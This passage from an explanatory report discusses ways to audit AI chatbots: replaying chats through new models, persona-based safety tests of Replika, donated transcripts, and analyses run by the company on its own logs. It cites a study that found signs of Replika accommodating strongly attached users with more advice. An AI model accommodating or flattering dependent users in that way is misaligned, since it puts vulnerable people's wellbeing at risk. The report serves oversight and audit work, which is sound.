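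| Independent researchers | Test accounts, and totals from the log | Chats that users have not donated |

Internal teams can test a new model on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labeled the results. OpenAI describes the method as imperfect, partly because usage changes over time. A team could similarly stop a replay where a user mentions warfarin and check whether the new model corrects the old advice. This method couldn't test notifications, because there is no last reply to rewrite when no chat is open.

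An internal team has the best access but the least independence, so it should not report to the people responsible for growth. A regulator can demand documents that the company would rather keep private. The history of the message limits would be especially useful, since it would show whether the company loosened them whenever usage fell.

Independent researchers can do a good deal of auditing without anyone's records. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the companion app Replika with nine invented users who had problems such as depression or an eating disorder. They collected 1,674 exchanges across 25 high-risk scenarios. The same approach would suit paired tests of follow-up, but researchers would have to wait weeks for each result unless the company let them speed up the clock on their test accounts.

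Researchers can also ask people to donate their chats, but the resulting evidence is patchy. For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, of which 145 were suitable. Donors chose what to share, and the transcripts did not show how they had set up their chatbots. The study found signs that Replika gives more advice to users who are strongly attached to it, but this may be because those users talk about different things. A paired test avoids that problem. Donated chats also would not show when an assistant had decided to stay silent.

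Min and colleagues warn that removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous, so companies shouldn't just give researchers their logs. Researchers could instead send their analysis to the company, which would run it on its own systems and return only totals. The researchers would still have to trust that the log is complete. A regulator could check this by setting up test accounts with known risks, such as a user who asks about back pain and later mentions warfarin, and seeing whether every one appears in the log.
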